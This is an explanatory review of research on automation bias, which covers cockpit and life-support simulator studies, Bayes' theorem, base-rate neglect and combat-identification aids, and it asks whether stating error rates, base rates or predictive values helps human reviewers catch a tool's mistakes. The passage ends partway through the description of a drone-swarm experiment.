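# Does showing error rates and base rates reduce automation bias in reviewers?

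## What automation bias is and who the reviewers are

A police officer runs a photograph of an unknown suspect through a face recognition system. The software compares it with every face in a database and returns a candidate list, the few faces it rates as most similar. The officer then compares the suspect with each candidate and decides whether any of them is the suspect. Sometimes the right answer is "none" because the suspect's face is not in the database, but the software may still return a list.

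The officer is there to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself, which leads to errors when the output is wrong. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the officer arrests a man because the software put him at the top of the list. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the software leaves the culprit off the list even though his photograph is in the database, and the officer drops a line of inquiry that other evidence supported.

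Overreliance is a wider term that means following a tool's output when it is wrong, or more often than its accuracy warrants, whatever the reason. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, reserve "automation bias" for cases where contrary evidence was available to the person. This restriction matters for face matching because two strangers can look so alike that a careful comparison finds no difference. An officer who makes that comparison and accepts the match has relied on a wrong output even though they checked it properly.

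Radiologists who read scans that software has marked are in much the same position as the officer, and so are pilots with a diagnostic aid, judges who receive risk scores and recruiters who receive ranked applicants. Their working conditions differ, since a pilot checks the aid while flying, whereas the officer may have nothing else on the screen. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting electrocardiograms. Experience does not reliably help either. In one of the early cockpit studies, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

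One proposed remedy is to tell reviewers how often the tool is wrong, how rarely the thing it looks for occurs, and how many people or items it searched. Whether that should work depends on why people accept wrong outputs. Research on that question began in aviation.

### The cockpit experiments

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers studied the effect through the 1990s, and in 1998 they defined automation bias by its cause, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

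The pilots' result left open whether automation had caused the misses, since people miss things without it too. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. Eighty students each "flew" eight trials on a simple simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a point on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the monitor could miss events or give faulty information but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the right choice in any conflict was to follow the instruments.

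Of the 100 events, the monitor handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six. Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Participants with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid nevertheless improved the total. Aided participants responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided participants to 83.68. Subtracting Skitka's averages shows that aided participants got about eleven more events right where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it was wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarised the published experiment as one in which unaided participants outperformed the others, but in the NASA report that is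 true only of the events on which the aid failed. Unaided participants also did unusually well on those events, getting about 97% right against 82% on the rest. If a tool fails on cases that people also find hard, as a face recognition system may with lookalikes, an unaided reviewer would get fewer of those cases right.

Participants underestimated the monitor's reliability. They put it at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct directives, when the true figure for each was 94%, so an accurate statement of its error rate would have raised their opinion of it. Participants who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of .66). According to the report's table of correlations, participants who estimated more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them, but the accompanying text draws the opposite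 conclusion, and a sample of 39 people is too small to give much support to either.

Instructions to verify had little effect on errors. In a second experiment, Skitka trained 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they could verify the monitor's directives, some were told they must, and some were told they must and were also taught the two errors people typically make. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Teaching students about the typical errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for those only told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. It had no effect on omission errors. Neither the on-screen prompt nor working in pairs affected either kind of error.

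Skitka then gave 70 students a written scenario, so they did not have to check the instruments themselves. In it, a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The scenario also gave each source's reliability as 50, 80 or 90%. The students chose the more reliable source and, across all 18 combinations, showed no preference for the computer. Two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, also produced no general preference for the computer, although participants leaned towards whichever source recommended taking action.

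These scenario results are the most encouraging early evidence for showing reviewers numbers. But they come from students who had no other task and were answering hypothetical questions about a conflict the experimenter had already pointed out. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to consult the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them.

### Attention, and how a wrong output gets through

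Parasuraman and Manzey developed this idea into a general account in a 2010 review. They connected automation bias with complacency, the older term for monitoring an automated process too little, and argued that both largely occur because people shift their attention from information the automation already covers to other things. How far they do so depends on the person, the situation and the tool. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise the review, the bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. Workload, time pressure and accountability also affect the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey saw the shift in attention as a conscious or unconscious response to overtrust.

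Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could verify by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the computer log recorded exactly what each student had opened. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and told them to check its diagnoses.

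In the first experiment, the aid was right 18 times and then wrong once. Of the 42 students who had it, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 followed the aid even though they had opened every reading they needed and all of those readings contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent much longer on the contradictory readings than on others, while those who missed it spent no extra time on them.

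To find out what had gone on in such cases, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation straight after the decision on a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students had accepted it, by three routes:

- Six had not checked everything.
- Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing".
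- One had seen the contradiction, could describe it, and had followed the aid without being able to give a clear reason.

Eleven errors is a small sample, and because the question came after the decision, we can't tell whether the four never took in the readings or misremembered them to fit what they had decided. Still, deliberate discounting of contrary evidence was rare.

The same experiment exposed half of the students to one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid continued to be right, but their checking stayed nearly complete. Both groups had received the same warning, so the difference came from seeing an error. The students were never shown an error rate. A printed rate is more exact than a warning that the aid is "not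 perfectly reliable", but it is still more like that warning than like seeing the aid fail.

### What a number can reach

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias along similar lines. They call it weak when the person never consults the contrary evidence and strong when the person knows of it but defers to the machine. An officer with the strong kind notices that the ears do not match but concludes that the software is more reliable. Learning that the software is often wrong gives this officer a reason to trust their own comparison. An officer with the weak kind has not compared the ears, so the same error rate helps only if it leads the officer to look more closely and to keep doing so through the fortieth search of the week.

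Which kind is more common may depend on how easily people can see the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues review studies by Skitka and co-workers in which a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when all the data were visible, but only weakly when people had to search for them. In face comparison, both photographs are shown side by side, so by that reasoning correcting beliefs should help officers who compare faces more than it helps pilots. However, the students who looked at the evidence without noticing what it showed also had it on screen.

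Three kinds of numbers can also give reviewers evidence that the photographs lack. The first is the tool's error rates, which include the hit rate (the share of real targets it flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of non-targets it flags). The second is the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real targets before the tool runs. The third is the size of the candidate pool, which is the number of people or items the tool searched. Pool size matters because a larger database holds more strangers who happen to resemble the suspect. Reviewers need Bayes' theorem to calculate from these figures how likely a given match is to be right, and few will apply it unaided.

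Unlike an error rate, a confidence score applies to a single output. It indicates the tool's confidence in that output, or the similarity it calculates between two faces. Scores vary from case to case, so a reviewer can use them to decide which outputs to check most closely. A fixed error rate of one in ten doesn't help the reviewer tell which outputs are likely to be wrong.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

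Because of that limit, a fall in overreliance is weak evidence that a remedy works. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a reviewer who rejects its answer gives the opposite one. The table shows three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
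| Rejects 20 at random | 80 | 8 | 18 | 74 |
| Rejects 10, of which 6 are wrong | 90 | 4 | 4 | 92 |

How often reviewers follow the tool is the easiest outcome to change, since a warning that only made them suspicious would change it. A reviewer who rejects outputs at random follows fewer wrong ones than a reviewer who accepts everything, so an experimenter who counted only the wrong outputs followed would report a success. To measure whether reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones, a study must also count the right outputs they reject. Psychologists have documented this opposite failure, called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err may abandon it even where it outperforms them.

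Final accuracy depends on both, and on what the reviewer can do after rejecting the tool's answer. In the table, rejecting an answer means choosing the opposite one, which is right whenever the tool was wrong. But an officer who correctly rejects the top candidate avoids a false arrest and still does not know who the suspect is.

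## What error rates and base rates should tell a reviewer

A tool that flags cases is right when it flags a real target or passes over a harmless case, and wrong when it raises a false alarm or misses a target. All the rates a reviewer might see come from counting these four outcomes. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the counts for an imagined scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo.

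| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,500 | 9,510 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Six rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of threats that the scanner flags | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless items that it flags | 500 ÷ 10,000 | 5% |
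| Overall accuracy | Share of all items that it gets right | 9,590 ÷ 10,100 | 95% |
| Base rate | Share of all items that contain a threat | 100 ÷ 10,100 | 1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged items that contain a threat | 90 ÷ 590 | 15% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged items that are harmless | 9,500 ÷ 9,510 | 99.9% |

The hit rate is the share of the 100 threats that set off an alarm, and the positive predictive value is the share of the 590 alarms that are real. Cazares links the difference to people's jobs. A developer tests the scanner on items whose contents she knows and wants to know how many of the threats it catches, which is 90%. An operator has only the alarm to go on and wants to know how likely it is to be real, which is 15%.

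Overall accuracy can mislead both of them when targets are rare. A scanner that never raised an alarm would miss every threat but still classify 10,000 of the 10,100 items correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99%, higher than that of Cazares's scanner.

### From a hit rate to the chance that an alarm is right

Bayes' theorem gets from the developer's rates to the operator's:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

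The numerator is the share of all cases that are correct alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms of any kind.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) applies Bayes' theorem to airport baggage screening. In its example, 1% of bags contain a threat, and a decision aid sounds an alarm for 95% of those bags and 5% of the rest. The chance that an alarm is right is (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 16%.

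The same calculation is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate intact. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the aid flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. So 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Of its 500 errors, 495 are false alarms and only five are misses.

If the base rate changes while the aid stays the same, its overall accuracy remains 95%, but the predictive values move a long way.

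| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.995% |

A developer who tested the aid on bags of which half held a threat would therefore measure a predictive value of 95%, which would be far too high for the airport. Somebody has to estimate the base rate where the reviewer works, which can be hard because nobody counts the threats that pass unnoticed. Cazares suggests making a rough estimate from historical data or intelligence tips.

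Bayes' theorem, written as odds, also shows how a reviewer should add their own evidence. Before the alarm, the odds of a threat are 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a bag with a threat as for a harmless one (95% ÷ 5%), so the alarm raises the odds to 19 to 99. Suppose the officer then sees a shape on the X-ray that is four times as common in bags with threats as in harmless ones. The odds rise to 76 to 99, a probability of 43%.

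This last step is valid only if the shape is evidence independent of the alarm. In face recognition, the resemblance a reviewer sees usually isn't independent, because the software picks out strangers for looking like the suspect. A strong resemblance between the suspect and a candidate on the list is therefore weaker evidence than the same resemblance in a man police found by other means.

Whether the officer should search a bag when an alarm has a 16% chance of being right depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with an unnecessary search. Du and colleagues write that, leaving this comparison aside, the officer needs to check only 16 bags out of 100 alarms by hand. But the officer doesn't know which 16. If he opened 16 of the flagged bags at random, he would find two or three of the 16 threats on average. Opening all 100 is worthwhile if missing a threat is more than about six times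 as bad as searching a bag, as it surely is at an airport.

A low predictive value is a poor reason to ignore a tool. Cazares imagines sending the 590 flagged cargo items to a second, more elaborate scanner. The base rate of threats among those items is 15% instead of 1%, which helps make more of the second scanner's alarms correct. It catches 88 of the 90 threats and wrongly flags 25 of the 500 harmless items, so 78% of the final alarms are right. A person who reviews flagged cases is in the same position as the second scanner, and can't find the ten threats that the first scanner missed.

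### How the size of the candidate pool changes the answer

In a face search, each comparison between the suspect and a stranger in the pool is a chance for a false match. An invented example shows how these chances add up. It assumes that:

- the software returns every face that passes a fixed similarity threshold
- it wrongly matches a stranger once in a million comparisons, whoever the stranger is
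- there is a 50% chance that the person sought is in the pool
- if the person is there, the software finds them 90% of the time.

Over 100 searches of a pool of a million faces, the software returns the right person about 45 times and a stranger about 100 times, so about 31% of the candidates are right. With the same false match rate and a pool of 10,000 faces, 100 searches return the right person about 45 times and a stranger only about once, so about 98% are right. An officer who reads "one false match in a million" as a one-in-a-million chance that this match is wrong has confused a false alarm rate with a predictive value. In the larger pool, the chance that a match is wrong is about 69%.

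Holding the 50% fixed is unrealistic, because a larger pool is more likely to include the suspect. Suppose the chance is 90% for the pool of a million and only 5% for the pool of 10,000. Then about 45% of candidates from the large pool are right, compared with 82% from the small one. But the large pool yields the right person in 81 of 100 searches, and the small pool in only four or five. An investigator can't use pool size to estimate the chance that a candidate is right without also judging how likely the suspect is to be in the pool, which depends on the case.

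Some systems have no threshold and always return a list of fixed length. A search that returns 20 different people returns at least 19 wrong ones, however good the software is. If the right person is on the list in 45 of 100 searches, then 45 of the 2,000 faces returned are right, or about 2%. A larger pool adds hardly any wrong candidates to such a list, but the 20 closest strangers out of a million will resemble the suspect more than the 20 closest out of 10,000.

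### Why a fixed number does not identify the wrong outputs

Suppose again that a tool gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A reviewer who cannot tell which answers are wrong and accepts 95% of them makes 14 errors on average, accepting 9.5 wrong answers and rejecting 4.5 right ones. If learning the tool's error rate makes this reviewer warier, so that they accept only 80%, they make 26 errors on average and do no better than the reviewer in the earlier table who rejected 20 outputs at random.

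If a tool is 90% accurate and a reviewer can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the reviewer's best policy is to accept all 100 answers and make ten errors. Accepting 90 at random to match the tool's accuracy, and rejecting the rest, produces 18 errors on average. Telling this reviewer the tool's true accuracy therefore gives them a reason to follow it more often.

A tool's overall error rate helps a reviewer choose between the tool's judgment and their own. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two ways to grade that choice. Under strategy grading, people rely on a tool appropriately if they defer to it when they can expect it to do better than they would. Under outcome grading, they rely on it appropriately only if they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer who gets 80 of 100 answers right alone always defers to a tool that gets 90 right.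 That reliance is appropriate under strategy grading, but under outcome grading the reviewer has over-relied ten times.

Many researchers use a version of the outcome standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. People can't do that just by knowing the tool's average accuracy.

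Signal detection theory has names for what the warier reviewer changed and what stayed the same. Sensitivity is how well someone separates targets from non-targets, and response bias is how readily they say "target". Here the reviewer's targets are the tool's wrong answers, and saying "target" means rejecting an answer. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of targets called targets) − z(share of non-targets called targets)

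where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 5% of everything rejects 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so d′ is zero. Rejecting 20% of everything also gives zero. Only the response bias has moved. By contrast, a reviewer who rejects six of the ten wrong answers and four of the 90 right ones has a d′ of about 2.

According to signal detection theory, someone who wants to make few errors should require stronger evidence before saying "target" when targets are rare. If a miss would be very harmful, they should accept weaker evidence. Both adjustments change response bias. Sensitivity depends on the evidence and how well the person uses it, so a number that is the same for every case can raise it only indirectly, for instance by making the person look harder.

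Tools have a response bias too, so the error rates on a label hold for only one setting of the alarm threshold. Cazares notes that lowering a scanner's threshold raises both its hit rate and its false alarm rate, and lowers its positive predictive value. Suppose the developer of the airport aid raised its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless bags instead of 5%. If the aid could still tell threats from harmless bags equally well, and on the theory's standard assumption of two normal curves of equal width, it would catch 83% of threats instead of 95%, and 46% of its alarms would be right instead of 16%.

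Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar distinction to divide a reviewer's losses. They compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who follows the tool equally often but in the best-chosen cases. For example, in 100 yes-or-no cases where the reviewer's own answer differs from the tool's, the tool might be right in 90, and the evidence might let an ideal reviewer spot all ten of its mistakes. A reviewer who follows the tool in 80 cases chosen at random gets 74 right. An ideal reviewer who must also follow it in exactly 80 gets 90 right, and without that limit gets all 100. So ten of the reviewer's 26 wrong answers come from following the tool too rarely, and 16 come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that stating the tool's accuracy could correct a mistaken belief about how often it is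 right. For the failure to use the evidence in each case, they suggest other remedies, such as incentives or a better display.

To choose the right cases to check, reviewers need a cue that varies from case to case and also predicts errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw a separate assessment from each source. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. The researchers made agreement uninformative on purpose, so it couldn't have helped anyone spot the errors. The result shows that people can treat a cue as evidence without knowing whether it predicts anything, and they could do the same with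 a confidence score.

### Why people misread the numbers

A number may not change a reviewer's judgment even when it should. People tend to give too little weight to how common something is once they have evidence about the particular case, which is called base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, traced it to judging by resemblance, where people ask how well a description fits a type and overlook how many people of that type there are.

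In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer instead of a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with more engineers. If the correct probability for a sketch is 50% in the group with 30 engineers, it is 84% in the group with 70. The two sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities.

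A problem about taxis is closer to the reviewer's position, because it includes a source with a stated error rate. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was green. A court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 green ones green, but also 17 of the 85 blue ones, so the chance that he is right is 12 in 29, or 41%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, reports that 147 people had answered essentially this problem in three earlier studies. Their median and most common answer was 80%.

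Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which participants chose between written arguments about which information mattered. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though another option correctly explained why the base rate mattered too. In another experiment she cites, Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and his participants showed no sign of noticing. Reviewers who see only a tool's hit rate may likewise not think to ask how rare the targets are.

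Participants did use base rates that seemed to bear on the case itself. Bar-Hillel kept the taxi problem's numbers but described two motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns. A test that was right four times in five pointed to the other motor. The median answer among 39 people was 40%, almost exactly the correct figure. But their answers varied widely, and four other stories with the same structure produced medians from 38% to 75%. In the published version of the work, Bar-Hillel (1980) states a general rule that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant dominate. By that rule, an officer looking at a striking match would give little weight to the size of the database, but might give more to a record of how often the software's past matches were wrong.

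Confusing the hit rate with the predictive value is a different mistake from ignoring the base rate, but in the taxi problem both lead to the same answer, 80%. They lead to different answers in a well-known breast screening problem, where the base rate is 1%, the hit rate 80% and the false alarm rate 9.6%, so a positive mammogram means cancer in 7.8% of cases. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70 and 80%. Ignoring the base rate, by treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely, would give 89%. The physicians' answers were closer to the hit rate, which suggests that many had mistaken it for the predictive value.

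### What natural frequencies improve

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that percentages made the screening problem harder. Stated as counts, or natural frequencies, the problem needs only two numbers. Of 1,000 women, eight with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. They tested this idea by giving 60 students 15 such problems in different formats. They scored an answer as Bayesian only if the figure was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students met this standard in 16% of answers with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

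The students' working also shows that they often mistook one rate for another. When the information was given as probabilities, 99 of 433 answers were the hit rate or a slight adjustment of it, and only 69 were Bayesian.

Merely rewording a percentage to refer to a group did not help. In a second experiment with 15 students, "80% of women with breast cancer" produced about as few Bayesian answers as "the probability is 80%". A label such as "flags 95% of threats" has the same weakness, because the reader still has to account for the base rate.

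The benefit extends to experts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians gave the Bayesian response 46% of the time when they saw frequencies. Pooled results from later studies are lower for both formats, about 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The students in 1995 also took more than an hour over their first 15 problems, while many reviewers have seconds for each case. Half of the students' answers still failed the test when the problem supplied the 8 and the 103 directly. A developer who knows the base rate can do the division once and tell reviewers that 16 of every 100 alarms are right.

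The tool may also have learned from data with the wrong base rates. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people online diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI system. In one condition, the system had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants then found it harder to rely on the system when it was right and not when it was wrong, and the system's skew and their base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers will correct for a tool's wrong base rates.

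### Predictions that experiments can test

Du and colleagues predicted that predictive values would help reviewers most and hit rates least. They expected a number to help more if it was direct, meaning the reviewer could act on it without further calculation, and if it differed between alarms and silences. Predictive values have both properties. Overall accuracy is direct but is the same for alarms and silences. Hit rates are the least direct, because the reviewer has to find the base rate, remember to use it and avoid mistaking the hit rate for the predictive value.

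Together with the arithmetic and the research on judgment, this leads to several predictions:

- **Overall accuracy** should move reliance towards what the tool deserves. The direction depends on whether reviewers had underestimated the tool, as Skitka's students did, or overestimated it.
- **Hit rates and false alarm rates** should help little on their own. Where targets are rare, they should lead reviewers to trust alarms too much.
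- **Predictive values** should make reviewers check alarms more carefully when targets are rare, and check silences less. This would reduce commission errors but could increase omission errors.
- **A bare base rate or pool size** should have little effect beside a striking match, unless the display also gives the consequence, such as "about 31 of every 100 candidates are right".
- **Sensitivity** should stay the same with any of these fixed numbers, so reviewers should be no better at telling a right alarm from a wrong one, unless the number prompts them to examine the evidence more closely. A confidence score could improve sensitivity directly, provided that it is lower when the tool is wrong.

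## Laboratory experiments that state how reliable an aid is

The simplest way to test the remedy is to give two groups the same imperfect aid, tell one group how often it errs, and compare what they do. Several experimenters have come close to this, mostly with military tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Du and colleagues reviewed these studies before running their own experiment, and suggested that the results conflict partly because the experimenters disclosed different numbers. Some gave participants the aid's overall accuracy, some a predictive value and some a hit rate. On their reading, disclosing overall accuracy or predictive values tends to help, and disclosing hit rates does not.

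### Overall accuracy

In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe showed people 200 slides of military terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. As Du and colleagues describe the study, some participants had an automated aid and others had a human one. After the last slide, the experimenters told half the participants how many errors the aid had made. Everyone then rated the aid and chose whether to rely on it for ten trials drawn at random from the 200.

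Participants who learned the number of errors rated the aid more favourably, whether it was a machine or a person, most likely because they had thought it worse than it was, as Skitka's students did with their monitor. This complicates the use of error rates to curb overreliance, because an accurate figure moves people's opinion towards the truth and can raise it if they had underrated the aid.

The ratings measure only what participants thought of the aid, and Du and colleagues do not say whether the figure changed anyone's choice to rely on the aid. Participants heard the figure after they had finished the work, so it could not have affected how carefully they looked at the slides.

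Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave participants an accuracy figure to use while supervising four uncrewed aircraft, whose software classified targets as enemy or friendly. According to Du and colleagues, participants who knew how often the software identified targets correctly adopted a more appropriate strategy and performed better. An accuracy figure can help a person supervising several aircraft decide how much to check, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular target is friendly.

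### Predictive values in combat identification

The most developed work on predictive values began with the problem of friendly fire. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project on an electronic aid for infantry. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query to a distant figure, and if the figure is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet replies. A reply means the figure is a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder is not working.

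Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated such an aid. Its "friendly" response was always correct, so participants only had to decide how to treat an "unknown" response. The experimenters told half of them the positive predictive value, here the chance that someone marked "unknown" was an enemy, and told the other half nothing.

The researchers used signal detection theory to measure reliance. Bryant explains that they calculated each participant's sensitivity and response bias from how often the participant shot enemies and how often he or she shot friends. They then compared that response bias with the best possible one. Counting how often participants fired at "unknown" figures would not have isolated reliance, because a participant who recognises an enemy uniform and fires has not relied on the aid.

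In the theory's standard form, a participant should fire when what they see is sufficiently more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. The ratio of the two likelihoods should exceed

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × (harm of shooting a friend ÷ harm of sparing an enemy)

where p is the chance that the figure is an enemy, given the aid's response. Suppose the two harms are equal. If half of all "unknown" figures are enemies, the threshold is 1, and the participant should fire when the figure looks more like an enemy than a friend. If 80% are enemies, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the participant should fire even at some figures who look rather more like friends. Someone who keeps the threshold at 1 in the second case relies on the aid too little. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on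 the harms as well as on the aid.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Bryant reports that telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. Wang and colleagues' study provides the clearest evidence among these studies that stating a number can correct reliance, because it included a group that saw no figure. The figure corrected response bias. Bryant does not report that it made participants better at telling enemies from friends, and a fixed number would not be expected to do so.

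The correlations in this experiment also hint at how stating an aid's reliability could fail to change how much people rely on it. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant interprets this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. Correlations can't establish that causal order, but they show that two people who hold the same belief about an aid's accuracy may use it differently.

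A second experiment in the project varied how participants activated the aid and the form of its response. Both features changed participants' trust in the aid, but generally not their reliance on it. Bryant concludes that differences between a simulated aid and a real prototype could change how much soldiers trust it. Trust ratings from a laboratory may therefore not hold in the field.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then tested four ways of displaying predictive values. They used either a pie chart or a mesh that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and placed it either with the aid's identification of the target or apart from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display and the identification were combined. They also had greater sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie chart.

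The gain in sensitivity is interesting because a reliability figure contains no information about what the target looks like. Perhaps people can take in a fading mesh at a glance and so have more time to examine the target, but the published summaries report no test of this. The experiment compared two ways of showing the figure, so it didn't measure how much better either was than showing no figure.

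Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found no such gain with sonar. Their participants viewed a series of simulated sonar returns and decided whether a target was present. Rings on the display indicated how likely a target was, but they did not improve participants' overall ability to distinguish targets from noise. Du and colleagues count this as a case where predictive values failed to help. But the sonar paper's title refers to "visualizing probability of detection", which normally means the hit rate, the chance of detecting a target that is present. If the rings showed a hit rate, the result would instead be evidence against showing hit rates.

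### Hit rates

The evidence from these experiments is thin. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people track a moving target, manage fuel and monitor gauges at the same time. Automation reset abnormal gauge readings, and participants had to step in when it failed to. The experimenters described its reliability as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", referring to its hit rate, the share of abnormal readings it corrected.

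Du and colleagues found no sign in this study that the information improved trust or performance. However, the participants who did not receive it came from an earlier experiment, so any other difference between the two studies could have hidden or produced an effect.

It is also unclear why the information failed. Du and colleagues argue that hit rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with a base rate. In the gauge task, though, "slightly above 50%" means that the automation leaves nearly half of the faults for the operator to detect, so people can tell that it needs watching without knowing the base rate. Participants may have understood this and still missed faults because the other two tasks took up their attention. If so, a predictive value would have worked no better.

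### Three kinds of number compared

In their own experiment, published online in 2019, Du and colleagues held the aid constant and varied only the kind of number used to state its reliability. Sixty university students controlled a simulated swarm of drones. They used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a crosshair, and on every trial they also searched four photographs from the drones for a threat, which was a person who appeared in one photograph or in none. The tracking task and the photographs were on separate displays, and switching between them took half a second, so a student who stopped to check the photographs lost control of the circle.

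An automated detector examined the photographs first. If it found a threat, the screen showed a red alert and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Otherwise the detector stayed silent. The student could then report a threat or do nothing, with or without looking at the photographs. Each trial lasted ten seconds.

Each student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, in an order that varied between students. A threat was present in 15 of every 50 trials, a base rate of 30%.

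| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 13 | 14 |
| False alarms | 11 | 4 |
| Missed threats | 2 | 1 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 31 |

One group of students learned the detector's overall accuracy, another learned both of its predictive values, and the last learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate. The correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag, or 100% minus the false alarm rate.

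The experimenters showed each group of students how to calculate its own figures from a table of counts, then gave them a new example and repeated the explanation until they got it right. They announced the figures before the experiment began and kept them on the screen throughout. Few reviewers get that much instruction about a tool's error rates.

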